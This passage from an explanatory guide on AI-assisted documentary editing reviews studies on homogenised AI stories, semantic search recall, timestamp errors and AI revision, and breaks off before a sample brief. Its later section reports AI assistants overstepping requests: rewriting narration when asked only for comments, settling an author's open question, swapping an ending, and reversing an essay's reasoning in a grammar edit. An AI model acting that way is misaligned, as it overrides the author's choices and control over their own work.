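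Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo have shown the same lack of variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with stories that people had posted on Reddit for the same prompts. For each story, an automated method picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. If one of the two came from the same model as the first story, the method usually picked it, in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the larger models. If the first story was by a person, the method picked another person's story over a model's only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a model's more than another person's. Making the models' output more random did little to help.

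*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports a cruder sign of the same thing. Of 20,000 stories generated with four models from different developers, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included characters' names, places and professions.

### The trade-off in other research

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no AI help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

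The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI and has little reason to stop in order to preserve variety across the stories.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, it used a standardised difference, Hedges' *g*. AI alone was about as creative as people alone (*g* = −0.05). People with AI did somewhat better than people without it (0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86).

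The diversity result rests on only six comparisons from four studies, and two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser, so it adds less independent support than its size suggests. In the meta-analysis, people beat AI at creative writing by 0.72, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. But the pooled studies date from before May 2025 and include many weak early models, so this result is a poor guide to what AI can write now.

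In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge by asking whether a good result needs a person at all. They collected 1,212 short solutions to three problems: improving cafeteria food, dealing with disruptive office parties and saving water. In one arrangement, a GPT-4 agent proposed a solution and another criticised it until the critic gave it ten out of ten, which took about four exchanges. In a second, both agents proposed and criticised. Trained judges rated both kinds of AI pair more creative than human pairs on all three problems.

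This fits the finding that human reviewers added little to Li and colleagues' stories. If an AI can criticise another AI's work effectively, quality alone is a weak reason to employ a person who only comments. The experiment is less informative about when a person should join in, because no pair combined a person with an AI. It also included no storytelling and did not measure how similar the solutions were, so the AI pairs could have produced excellent cafeteria plans that all proposed the same thing.

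The closest independent test of Li and colleagues' result comes from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They collected one-sentence scientific hypotheses and stories of three to five sentences, varying who supplied the ideas and who wrote the final text. The texts were more diverse when the AI supplied the ideas and people wrote than when the roles were reversed.

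That seems to count against human planning, but part of the explanation is that the people who wrote from AI ideas also had the final say over the text, as the revisers did in Li and colleagues' experiment. The AI's ideas were also only phrases of three to five words, whereas Li and colleagues required plans of at least 60 words. A few phrases leave an AI much more to fill in, so a plan probably needs some detail to shape the result.

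Nguyen and colleagues also found that AI can produce variety without human help. In a smaller test with two of the hypothesis tasks, judges sorted batches of 20 answers into groups that expressed the same idea. People's answers fell into 7.5 groups on average, and a single AI model's answers into 1.8. Using ten models with different invented personalities raised the number to 7.2. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of AI-generated product ideas, reports that varied starting points restored as much diversity as human guidance did. Without varied starting points, repeated AI refinement kept converging on the same supposedly novel features, such as scents.

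Li and colleagues had less success with personalities, which made AI stories more diverse but not as diverse as human ones. Homogenisation may still turn out to be fixable, but more variety wouldn't necessarily give people more control. An outline written from the viewpoint of an invented crime-novel enthusiast might make the school film unlike any other without bringing it closer to what the editor wanted to say.

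### Planning first, then asking for alternatives

A person can plan before or after seeing an AI's ideas. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments supporting a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who began alone ended up with ideas less similar to the AI's, scoring 0.65 on the researchers' measure compared with 0.90 for the other group. They also felt more ownership of their ideas, rating it 5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.0. The variety within each person's ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups.

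This supports writing a plan before looking at an AI outline, since people who see the outline first may stick too closely to it. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) adds some support with an exploratory analysis, in which people's ideas became less diverse when they refined them with an AI that led the process or made suggestions.

But people who plan alone for too long can lose some of the benefit of AI. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three a product-design task with 15 minutes to generate ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for a final review. Experts rated the creativity of the proposals at 4.88 when teams could use AI only while generating ideas, 4.52 when they could use it only while selecting, and 4.39 when they had no AI. The small gain from using AI later could have been due to chance.

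Teams with early access to AI had about 20 ideas to choose from, compared with about four for teams without AI, and they discarded most of them. Teams with late access often used the AI to start generating ideas again. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals weren't detectably better. Huang and colleagues argue that teams adopted these late ideas without weighing them against alternatives.

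Early access also had a drawback. Teams that had it wrote down an average of only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. A sensible order would therefore be for people to write their own ideas first, then ask the AI for alternatives, and then choose. None of these experiments tested that whole sequence. Continuous access did as well as early access, though, so people don't need to switch the AI off after choosing. They should use its later suggestions only if they are better than what is already in the film.

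### The plan and the last pass for the school film

The school editor should write the story plan after watching the 40 hours of footage but before seeing any AI outline. The plan needs to specify who the film follows, which events change something, what causes what, how the film ends and what to leave out. A brief idea such as "a film about loss and community" isn't enough, because it leaves the AI too much to fill in.

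Li and colleagues' labelling scheme includes a useful test for story elements. Something counts as one only if removing it would change a one-clause summary of the story. "The caretaker learns about the closure from a pupil" counts because the film would tell a different story without it. An AI could replace "atmospheric shots of the corridors" with almost anything, and the summary would stay the same.

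Next, the editor can ask the AI for two or three different outlines and compare them with the plan, since one may be better. If the AI suggests opening with the last school dinner and the editor prefers that to the original opening, the editor exercises narrative judgement in adopting it. Because the plan is written down, the editor can see what changed and what the film gave up.

The editor should then choose a structure before building the rough cut. An AI suggestion that arrives in week three should have to replace something specific, or the film may fill up with good scenes that nobody has compared.

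The editor should also make the last pass and be free to make substantial changes. Human revisers made a difference by dropping and transforming parts of the story. An editor who only shortens shots and smooths joins is doing roughly what the AI revisers did. For example, the editor might reserve the last three working days, using the first two to remove or reorder scenes and the third to watch the whole film again. The AI can still prepare subtitles and versions for other platforms afterwards. If it changes the selection or order of clips, the editor needs to watch the film again to make the final decision.

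Li and colleagues never tested a chain in which the same person wrote the plan and made the final revision, so the case for doing both combines two separate results. There is some reason to expect the two to work well together, because the school editor would know what the film was meant to convey and could tell when a polished scene no longer conveyed it. The study's human revisers, by contrast, were new to the story and worked from an AI's draft of an AI's plan.

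## Setting up AI search and testing what it misses

Once the school editor has a plan, a search tool can help find the footage the plan calls for, such as every remark about the closure. Many current tools use semantic search, which looks for similar meaning instead of matching words. A search for "parents worried about the closure" can find a clip of a mother wondering where her son will go in September, even though she uses none of those words.

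### How semantic search works

The software first builds an index. It divides the footage into clips, transcribes the speech and describes the pictures. A model called an encoder then turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, like the ones Li and colleagues used to compare stories. Some systems encode the pictures directly. The system in *Integrated Semantic and Temporal Alignment for Interactive Video Retrieval* (2025) uses an encoder that handles both text and images, so it can compare a typed request with a picture that has no description.

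When the editor types a request, the encoder turns that into a vector too, and the software compares it with the vector of every clip. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the software multiplies the numbers in the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the vectors, |a| and |b|. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

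Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The request is (3, 4), the clip of the worried mother is (4, 3), and a clip of the caretaker silently locking the gate is (5, 0). All three vectors have a length of 5. The mother's clip scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the caretaker's scores (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60. The software returns the highest-scoring clips, perhaps 20 of them. The score measures only how much a clip resembles the request, so if 20 other clips score above 0.60, the editor won't see the caretaker's clip, even if it would make the best ending.

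### How Clips2Story narrows the footage

Wang, Xu and Dong (2026), in *Clips2Story*, describe a system that makes a short video from a pool of clips and a single keyword. It works in five steps:

1. It transcribes each clip and identifies the speakers.
2. It writes a caption for the clip's middle frame.
3. It adds the objects and background that it detects in the picture.
4. It turns the transcript and caption into a vector and compares this with the keyword by cosine similarity.
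5. It passes the best-matching clips, up to a total of 15 minutes, to a planning model (GPT-5.2), which selects clips and puts them in order.

The planning model never receives anything outside those 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues set the limit because descriptions of a whole film overload the model. Their 100 test videos averaged 46 minutes, so the model received about a third of the material. It would receive only one minute in 160 of the school footage, which is half as much material as the finished film needs.

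The editor could raise the limit. Clips2Story aimed for videos of three to five minutes, so its pool was three to five times as long as the finished video. The same ratio would give the school film a pool of 90 to 150 minutes, still at most about 6% of the footage. Any tool that shows only its best matches has a similar cut-off, including one that places ranked suggestions on an editing timeline.

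Footage can also become hard to find during indexing, before the search ranks any results. When the caretaker locks the gate without speaking, his transcript is empty, so the match depends on the caption of the clip's middle frame. Captioning whole clips instead of middle frames made little difference in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they had cut their clips from finished videos, and the documentary shots averaged about four seconds. Raw takes are much longer. In the trial footage that Hector (2024) edited for *The Poetics of Process*, a doctoral study of documentary editing, takes averaged two and a half minutes, so a caption of the middle frame can miss much of what happens. Dividing long takes into pieces of about ten seconds before indexing them would reduce this problem.

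The search found relevant clips. When the researchers replaced it with a random selection, the match between the keyword and the speech in the resulting videos fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Fifteen viewers rated the version with added narration more coherent than another automatic system's videos (4.43 out of 5 versus 3.17). But none of the tests measured how much useful footage the search left out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off may discard B-roll (supplementary shots, such as an empty corridor), which a story may need even if it has little to do with the keyword.

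### Timestamps, characters and causes

A search tool may also misreport what is in the footage. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System*, found that AI models could write coherent summaries of long videos but gave unreliable timestamps, lost track of characters and had trouble connecting causes with effects. In one of their tests, different systems wrote indexes of eight films. The indexes were used to answer 39 questions about the films, and 20 people scored the answers. Timestamp accuracy averaged 1.5 out of 5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash's index and 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

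Ding and colleagues' own system scored 4.7 even though it used the weaker model. It processed each film in short segments, carried a running summary from each segment to the next, and then corrected inconsistencies. An editor choosing a tool should therefore ask how it builds its index as well as which model it uses.

More recent models still misplace events. In *OmniCompass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models when particular events happened in videos averaging about six minutes. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true intervals, divided by the total time the two covered. If an event runs from second 100 to second 110 and the model answers 105 to 115, the intervals overlap for 5 seconds and cover 15, so the score is 33%.

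Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 33% when the question described the event in words alone, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 31%. About a third of Gemini's answers scored at least 50%, so the others averaged no more than about 24%. An editor would still see the event if an answer were five seconds off, but some of these answers must have been much further off.

The models received only 49 to 64 frames from each video, or one every six or seven seconds on average, and no sound. On a separate set of questions that depended on sound, adding it raised Gemini's score on a stricter timing measure by 29 points. A tool that samples more frames and uses the soundtrack may do considerably better.

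AI search can also misplace events in long recordings. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026), a study of timing errors, found that its base model located events least accurately near the end of long videos. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, placed 40% of its answers for long videos in the first 2% of the running time. Splitting long recordings before indexing may help, but the editor should still play the footage around each result.

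The evidence on characters and causes is more mixed. On Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the models tested did better on causes than on counting or on where things were in the picture. Feature films are harder. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) used AI to generate more than 6,300 questions from the screenplays of 94 films. A typical question asks how one character's trust in another has changed, and the answers draw on scenes spread over 23 minutes on average.

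The best model working from pictures and subtitles included 28% of the points a complete answer required, compared with 51% for the best model working from the screenplay. Search tools often work from captions, which lost information. Replacing the pictures with captions lowered one model's combined score for completeness and accuracy from 0.30 to 0.24. The score was 0.20 when the model searched the film with tools instead of receiving all of it.

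Shaar and colleagues tested only open models, so the strongest commercial ones may do better. However, *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), a survey of research on video understanding, also reports that models struggle to follow characters across scenes and to explain causes consistently. Even correct answers can be misleading. *Video-HolmesV2* (2026) describes a model that ignored the video and recalled the plot of the original television drama from its training data. Models can't do this with the school footage, because none has been trained on a synopsis of it. If the editor asks for every scene in which the caretaker changes his mind about the closure, the results will need checking and will probably miss some scenes.

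### What a search makes findable

Correct timestamps would not resolve anlen and Cizek's objection that AI logging favours what machines can easily classify, such as clear speech, recognisable faces and familiar categories like "protest" or "family". A hesitation, an ambiguous glance or a remark from off camera may get the wrong label or none. Editors with a deadline then use what they can find, and documentaries become tidier and more alike.

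This is an argument by anlen and Cizek, who don't measure the size of the effect. Some of the measurements above support parts of it. Shaar and colleagues found that captions and subtitles leave out visual evidence. In Clips2Story, speech strongly influenced the order of the clips. The researchers scored how closely the planning model's order matched the original video's, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. Removing the transcripts lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.01, while removing the visual descriptions didn't lower it. But these results concern automatic systems, and an editor using one might notice what it misses.

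Hector's research comes closer to showing an effect on a finished film. He edited the same 17 hours of trial footage twice. For the first film, he searched and read AI transcripts, skimmed the pictures at high speed and wrote a plan on paper before cutting. For the second, he watched everything in real time and gradually removed what he didn't need, as editors often did when they worked on celluloid. The first film runs 33 minutes and arranges the testimony to follow the events of the accident. The second runs 56 minutes and follows the trial.

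When Hector was skimming and working from transcripts, the defence lawyer's pauses seemed awkward and the order of the witnesses disjointed. After watching in real time, he realised that the lawyer paused for emphasis or to signal disbelief, and that both sides had called their witnesses in order of increasing impact. A text search can't find a meaningful pause unless someone has labelled it.

Ten experienced editors watched both films in random order. All of them noticed a difference in style and attributed it to the editing process, but they disagreed about which film was better. Some found the first engaging and efficient, while others found it rushed and preferred the second for its detail.

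This documented case doesn't measure the effect of AI transcripts, because Hector changed how he assembled the film as well as how he viewed the footage and can't separate the two effects. He also knew the material from the first film by the time he made the second, and he had long suspected that method affects style. He asked the editors he interviewed about the link between process and result, which may have encouraged them to see one. In an article for POV, a documentary magazine, Hector concludes that editing tools don't force a choice on anyone but "make strong recommendations".

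Search may also affect serendipity, the unexpected discovery of something valuable. The Spanish film editors valued such discoveries, like the car that one of them found while looking for a palm tree. For *Exploring Serendipity in Information Seeking for Digital Collections*, Shashwat, Xue and Lee (2026) surveyed 30 people who used collections such as newspaper archives. Participants who rated their collection higher for leading them to unexpected material also tended to report more serendipity, with a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the survey measured impressions, and a strong correlation is unsurprising because both sets of questions asked about unexpected encounters.

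One survey participant said that an AI tool for finding similar pictures in old newspapers had turned up images they couldn't otherwise have found. Another said that features meant to create serendipity in other collections had pushed them towards useless material. AI search can therefore both lead to chance finds and prevent them, and the survey doesn't show which happens more often.

### When nobody can watch everything

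Hector thinks film editors must watch all their raw footage in real time, but his own figures show why many don't. He writes in POV that documentary makers used to shoot about 30 minutes of footage for each minute of film, and that digital cameras raised this to about 300, while the time allowed for editing stayed about the same. He estimates that watching the raw footage for *The War Tapes*, a 2006 documentary, would have taken about 40 weeks, which would use up the whole editing period of most feature documentaries.

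With an archive that large, a search that misses some material may still find more than people would. Someone who can watch only a tenth of the archive has to choose that tenth, often from old labels and memory. A search for children singing might turn up a forgotten concert on a tape labelled "roof repairs". Since nobody would watch the whole archive, it is fairer to compare the search with what people would find in the part they could watch.

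The school editor can watch all 40 hours, but this may take eight working days rather than five. Hector reports that editors often spend only about five hours on a day of viewing, half as long as on a day of cutting. The editor can watch a random sample first to learn early on how far to trust the search. With 400 hours of footage, a sample might be all anyone could watch.

### A recall test

Recall is the share of the relevant items in a collection that a search finds. All the figures in this example are invented.

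Before watching anything, the editor writes down the searches they plan to run and how many results they will look at for each. They then divide the 40 hours into 240 ten-minute blocks and choose 24 at random, four hours in total. They watch these blocks without AI transcripts, labels or summaries and mark every moment that might be useful. Finally, they run the planned searches on all the footage and count how many marked moments appear among the results they planned to look at.

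Suppose the editor marks 30 useful moments and the searches find 21 of them:

recall = 21 / 30 = 70%

The sample is a tenth of the footage, so 30 useful moments in it suggest about 300 in total. If the searches miss 30% of those, the results will leave out about 90.

This estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 moments. The 95% interval for recall is about 52% to 83%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples. Even if the total of 300 were right, the search could plausibly have missed between 50 and about 145 moments. Based on this test, the search could be mediocre or fairly good, but it is very unlikely to find nearly everything.

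The interval should be wider still if the moments come in clusters. Ten of them might come from one school assembly, and a search that finds one will probably find most of the others. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of moments per scene, and *r* measures how strongly moments from the same scene tend to be found or missed together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the 30 moments come from six scenes with five moments each, and *r* is 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The 30 moments then provide only as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 45% to 87%. Choosing many short blocks instead of one four-hour stretch reduces clustering.

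The editor can also check which kinds of moments the searches miss. Suppose 18 of the 30 moments depend on what someone says and 12 on a look, an action or a silence. If the searches find 16 of the spoken moments and 5 of the others, recall is 89% for speech and 42% for the rest. That gap would be evidence for anlen and Cizek's argument in this footage. If the rates were similar, the editor would have less reason to worry about it.

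Editors miss things too. If the searches also find four useful moments that the editor overlooked, the sample contains at least 34 useful moments, of which the searches found 25 and the editor found 30. The test also counts only what seemed useful at the time, and the editor's view may change. The children's packed lunches might seem irrelevant in week one and become the opening scene in week three.

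### Finding what the searches missed

Watching the sample before reading any AI summaries makes the test fairer and helps the editor form their own view of the material. Someone who has just read that a scene shows "conflict" is likely to look for conflict in it. If the schedule allows, the editor should also watch the rest of the footage before reading its summaries.

Varying the queries can recover some of the missing moments. *EVISTA* (2026), which presents a video search system, gives the example of a question about a village whose answer was only in the speech. A semantic search with the full description didn't return the right moment among its top 1,000 frames, but a search of the speech for "growing betel" returned it first. This is a single case, but trying both kinds of search takes little time. For the closure, the school editor could search the speech for "last day" and "September",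 the pictures for packing boxes, and any visible text for "closing". Some tools also accept an image from the results as the next query, which helps when a shot is hard to describe.

The editor should also check clips that the search ranks low or can't classify. For example, they could watch 30 randomly chosen clips from below the cut-off, or list all the clips with an empty transcript or no labels, where a silent gesture is most likely to be. anlen and Cizek would like tools to help by flagging anomalies and showing what remains unclassified.

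Finally, the editor needs an unfiltered view, such as a timeline of all the footage in the order it was shot. Each search result should link to its place in the full recording, much as Neo links its answers to the original articles. *VideoTrail* (2026) describes an interface that highlights search results on a map of the whole video, so that users can explore nearby segments. The editor might then find the car that the search missed next to the palm tree.

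The editor should test the improved searches on new footage, such as another 24 random blocks they haven't watched yet, and write the searches down before viewing starts. If the new searches find 27 of the original 30 moments, that doesn't show that recall has risen to 90%, because the editor wrote them knowing which moments the first set had missed.

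## Instructing the AI to advise without taking over

Once the school editor has found the footage, an AI can comment on the plan, the narration or a sequence of clips, but it can also make changes the editor didn't ask for. Suppose the editor asks what is unclear in a passage of narration, and the AI rewrites the passage instead. The editor wanted to leave open whether the caretaker knew about the closure before the parents did, but the new version has him "already preparing" for it. It also replaces the planned ending, in which he silently locks the gate, with children waving goodbye. The editor may notice that the passage reads more smoothly but miss that the AI has settled an open question and replaced an unusual ending with a conventional one.

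### How much a light edit changes

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had revised their drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT, using expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the whole essay to correcting only the grammar.

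Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready and dropped "perhaps".

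Some students may have ignored good advice, so a smaller revision isn't necessarily better. The expert feedback also covered content, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. But the feedback can't fully explain the models' changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without it.

Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice only partly works. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured 13 features of style in 300 personal stories before and after GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them. When the prompt asked the models to improve a story while preserving its meaning, they used 31% fewer contractions and 67% more commas, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The average change across all features was 1.11 times the typical spread. Asking the models to keep the author's voice and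 emotional tone reduced that change by 32%, to 0.76.

With that instruction, the models added less emotional language, but they still cut first-person pronouns and words such as "because". An editor who wants to keep these should probably name them in the prompt, although van Nuenen didn't test such a detailed request. None of the prompts asked for a light edit, either, so the figures only cover requests to improve the text.

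The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, with average cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But a similarity score for a whole text can stay high when a single "not" or "perhaps" disappears, and those words may matter most to the author. The high scores therefore don't necessarily conflict with the changed conclusions that Abdulhai and colleagues found.

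It is hard to say how much of a prose edit was unnecessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked. Computer code allows a more exact measurement. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 working programs, so they knew the minimal repair. They then calculated:

excess editing = share of the code the model changed − share the minimal repair changes

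If a repair requires changing 2% of a program and the model changes 22%, the excess is 0.20. The average excess across 50 model settings was 0.195. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average by about a third, to 0.131, and slightly more of the programs worked. The request reduced excess editing in every setting, but the choice of model mattered too. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning set to high, went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's score barely changed because it already made small edits.

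Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that AI-edited texts differed only slightly from their human sources in variety of vocabulary and in entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Measures of style also distinguished edited texts from AI-generated ones much better than from human ones. Editing therefore seems to preserve more of the writer's style than generation does. But an edit can preserve the style and still change the conclusion, so the school editor should see every change marked against the original.

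### Open questions and unusual choices

Models may settle open questions partly because of how companies train them. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) argues that current training methods usually treat ambiguity as a failure to follow instructions, whereas literary theorists value it because readers have to fill the gaps. An assistant trained this way might treat the caretaker's silence as missing information. This explanation is plausible, but the models' lower uncertainty alone doesn't show that training caused it.

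Conventional story choices can also survive careful polishing. *StoryScope* (2026) tested a classifier that recognises AI fiction from narrative features, such as simple chains of cause and effect and openly stated themes. Gemini removed clichés, overwritten prose and similar faults from 278 stories it had generated. After this editing, the classifier's score, which reflects both missed stories and false alarms, fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. An editor who removes the clichés from AI narration may likewise leave the story itself conventional.

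*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether assistants support people's ability to shape their own future, gives more direct evidence on unusual preferences. In one part, simulated users cared strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to make a decision where that value conflicted with an ordinary benefit, such as money. Models scored well if they helped the user act on the odd value and badly if they steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. The 25 models tested averaged 42%. Anthropic's models averaged only 25% on this part, although they supported agency best overall.

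Ending a documentary on a locked gate also gives up a conventional benefit, perhaps a more satisfying finish. But these tests didn't involve creative work, and it may be sensible to talk someone out of a job they chose because its title is a palindrome. The results are a reason to tell the AI which unusual choices are deliberate, but they don't show how often it would replace them.

### Stated aims and measured behaviour

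AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat a user's instructions. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it updated on 18 August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) quotes a clause requiring the assistant to try to follow all applicable instructions unless they conflict with an instruction of higher authority. The assistant should therefore try to follow a user's instruction such as "Leave the ending alone."

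One of the Spec's examples shows the limits of this approach. A developer has built a bot that must always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The bot should provide only one, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's. Similarly, the maker of an editing tool could tell the model to always return polished text, and the school editor might never see that instruction.

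An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, commits the company to customisability and to people's freedom to create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". This protects an author from refusals more than from an assistant that helps too much.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so an editor can't assume that it covers every tool built on an Anthropic model.

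Both companies acknowledge that their models may not fully meet these aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec, a formal framework for model behaviour, as partly a target that the company's models don't yet meet perfectly. Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document's ideals.

Guo and Wolfe used 596 prompts to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the text-related parts of the Spec. GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts were mostly simple, and the overall score doesn't separately measure respect for an author's intentions. GPT-5.4 also changed all 13 of van Nuenen's style features when asked to improve stories, so a model can score high on the Spec and still restyle a writer's work heavily.

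Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model asks when a request lacks crucial information, which is more useful for an editor to know. The average score was 24%, and 12 older models scored under 10%. Four of the newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Models now ask much more often, at least in response to single messages from simulated users.

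A brief can also discourage the AI from asking questions. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. Other models were less sensitive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old. Still, an editor who writes a long brief should check that the AI keeps asking questions.

### Tying comments to passages

An assistant that only comments on a text can still be hard to use if it's unclear which words each comment refers to. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) built a system that attaches each AI comment to a passage in Microsoft Word. The model has to copy the exact words it is commenting on. If those words occur more than once, the system widens the selection to the sentence, then the paragraph, until it finds a unique match. It discards any comment on words that aren't in the document.

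The researchers compared this with a chat window in a study of 22 university students. Each student revised four essays, two with each system, and had eight minutes per essay. In one task they worked on grammar, word choice and style, and in the other on argument and structure.

| Average result | Anchored comments | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of essay changed, grammar and style task | 6.8% | 22.5% |
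| Words per paste, grammar and style task | 35 | 199 |
| Words per paste, structure task | 69 | 186 |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with having felt in control | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 81 | 52 |

In the structure task, the two systems didn't differ significantly in how much of the essay changed. This makes sense, because moving an argument affects a lot of text no matter where the advice appears.

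The study doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. Comments averaged 29 words and chat replies 302, so chat gave students much more text to copy. One participant described pasting in the whole revised essay after reading it. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from getting short comments instead of a rewritten essay. The students also hadn't written the essays themselves, which may have made them more willing to accept a rewrite.

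For the school film, the editor can ask for comments that give a timecode and quote the line they refer to. Lou and colleagues suggest extending anchoring to video timelines but didn't test it. The editor can copy one of their safeguards by ignoring any comment whose quotation isn't in the transcript. Because of the extra mental effort, it would be sensible to ask for comments on one scene at a time.

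### What an interface leads writers to expect

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* examined how the appearance of a writing tool affects people's sense of control. Nine professional and nine non-professional writers each used one of three tools: a chat with a robot called Wordsworth, a panel of menus and sliders called Autowrite, or a sparkling button called Magic Quill. All three used the same model to continue the writer's text, and Autowrite's sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity" had no effect.

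The interviews led to a taxonomy of three kinds of control and three kinds of ownership, all of which describe what writers feel:

| Kind | What it rests on | Example from the school film |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit control | Using buttons, settings or direct requests | Asking for comments on one scene |
| Implicit control | Existing text that influences what the AI adds | Supplying narration for the AI to continue |
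| Writing process control | Fitting AI output into one's usual way of working | Cutting and rewriting suggested lines |
| Stylistic ownership | The writer's voice and choice of words | Phrasing the narration |
| Conceptual ownership | Ideas, themes and direction | Building the film around the caretaker |
| Effort-based ownership | Time and thought spent on the work | Reworking the ending for days |

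Writers who used Autowrite looked for control in its menus and sliders. One said that being able to adjust the settings made users more confident, while another noticed that the sliders made little difference. A setting can therefore lead writers to expect, and even feel, influence that they don't have. If the school editor's tool has a slider for preserving style, the editor can run the same passage several times at each end of the scale. If results from opposite ends differ no more than results from the same end, the slider has little effect.

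The study also found that writers using the robot chat cared more about contributing ideas, perhaps because a chat seems to invite discussion. The evidence for this finding is weaker, since only six people used each tool and one of the four participants quoted on this point had used Autowrite.

Professional writers tended to base their sense of ownership on style, and non-professionals on ideas. An AI that rephrases every sentence but keeps the plot might therefore bother a novelist more than it would bother someone who mainly wants to get an idea across. An editor should decide whether style or ideas matter more before telling the AI what to leave alone.

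### Disagreeing without making the change

An assistant can defer to the editor without withholding useful criticism. If the locked gate makes viewers think that the caretaker has lost his job, the editor needs to know, and the assistant can say so plainly without moving the clip.

Sturgeon and colleagues treat some disagreement as support for a person's agency, because people can't pursue their goals well with false information. In one set of tests, a simulated user sent a paragraph containing an error and made no request. Models scored well if they pointed out the error, but the average score was only 40%. Most models typically ignored the error, though they didn't repeat it. An AI that deferred in this way would leave the wrong closing date in the school editor's narration.

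Advice may also interfere less with a writer's work than generated text does. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to an AI. Those who used it little or only for information and advice wrote essays similar to those of people without AI, and rated them about the same for creativity and voice. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start.

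Leaving changes to the author has drawbacks. The editor may reject good advice, much as the AI revisers in the story-writing experiment ignored human reviewers' comments, and this may make the film worse. Requiring permission for every misspelt subtitle would also waste time. A brief should therefore let the AI make small corrections that are easy to check, and require it to raise serious problems even when the editor hasn't asked.

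### A sample brief for the school film

The editor might give the AI this invented brief at the start of each session:

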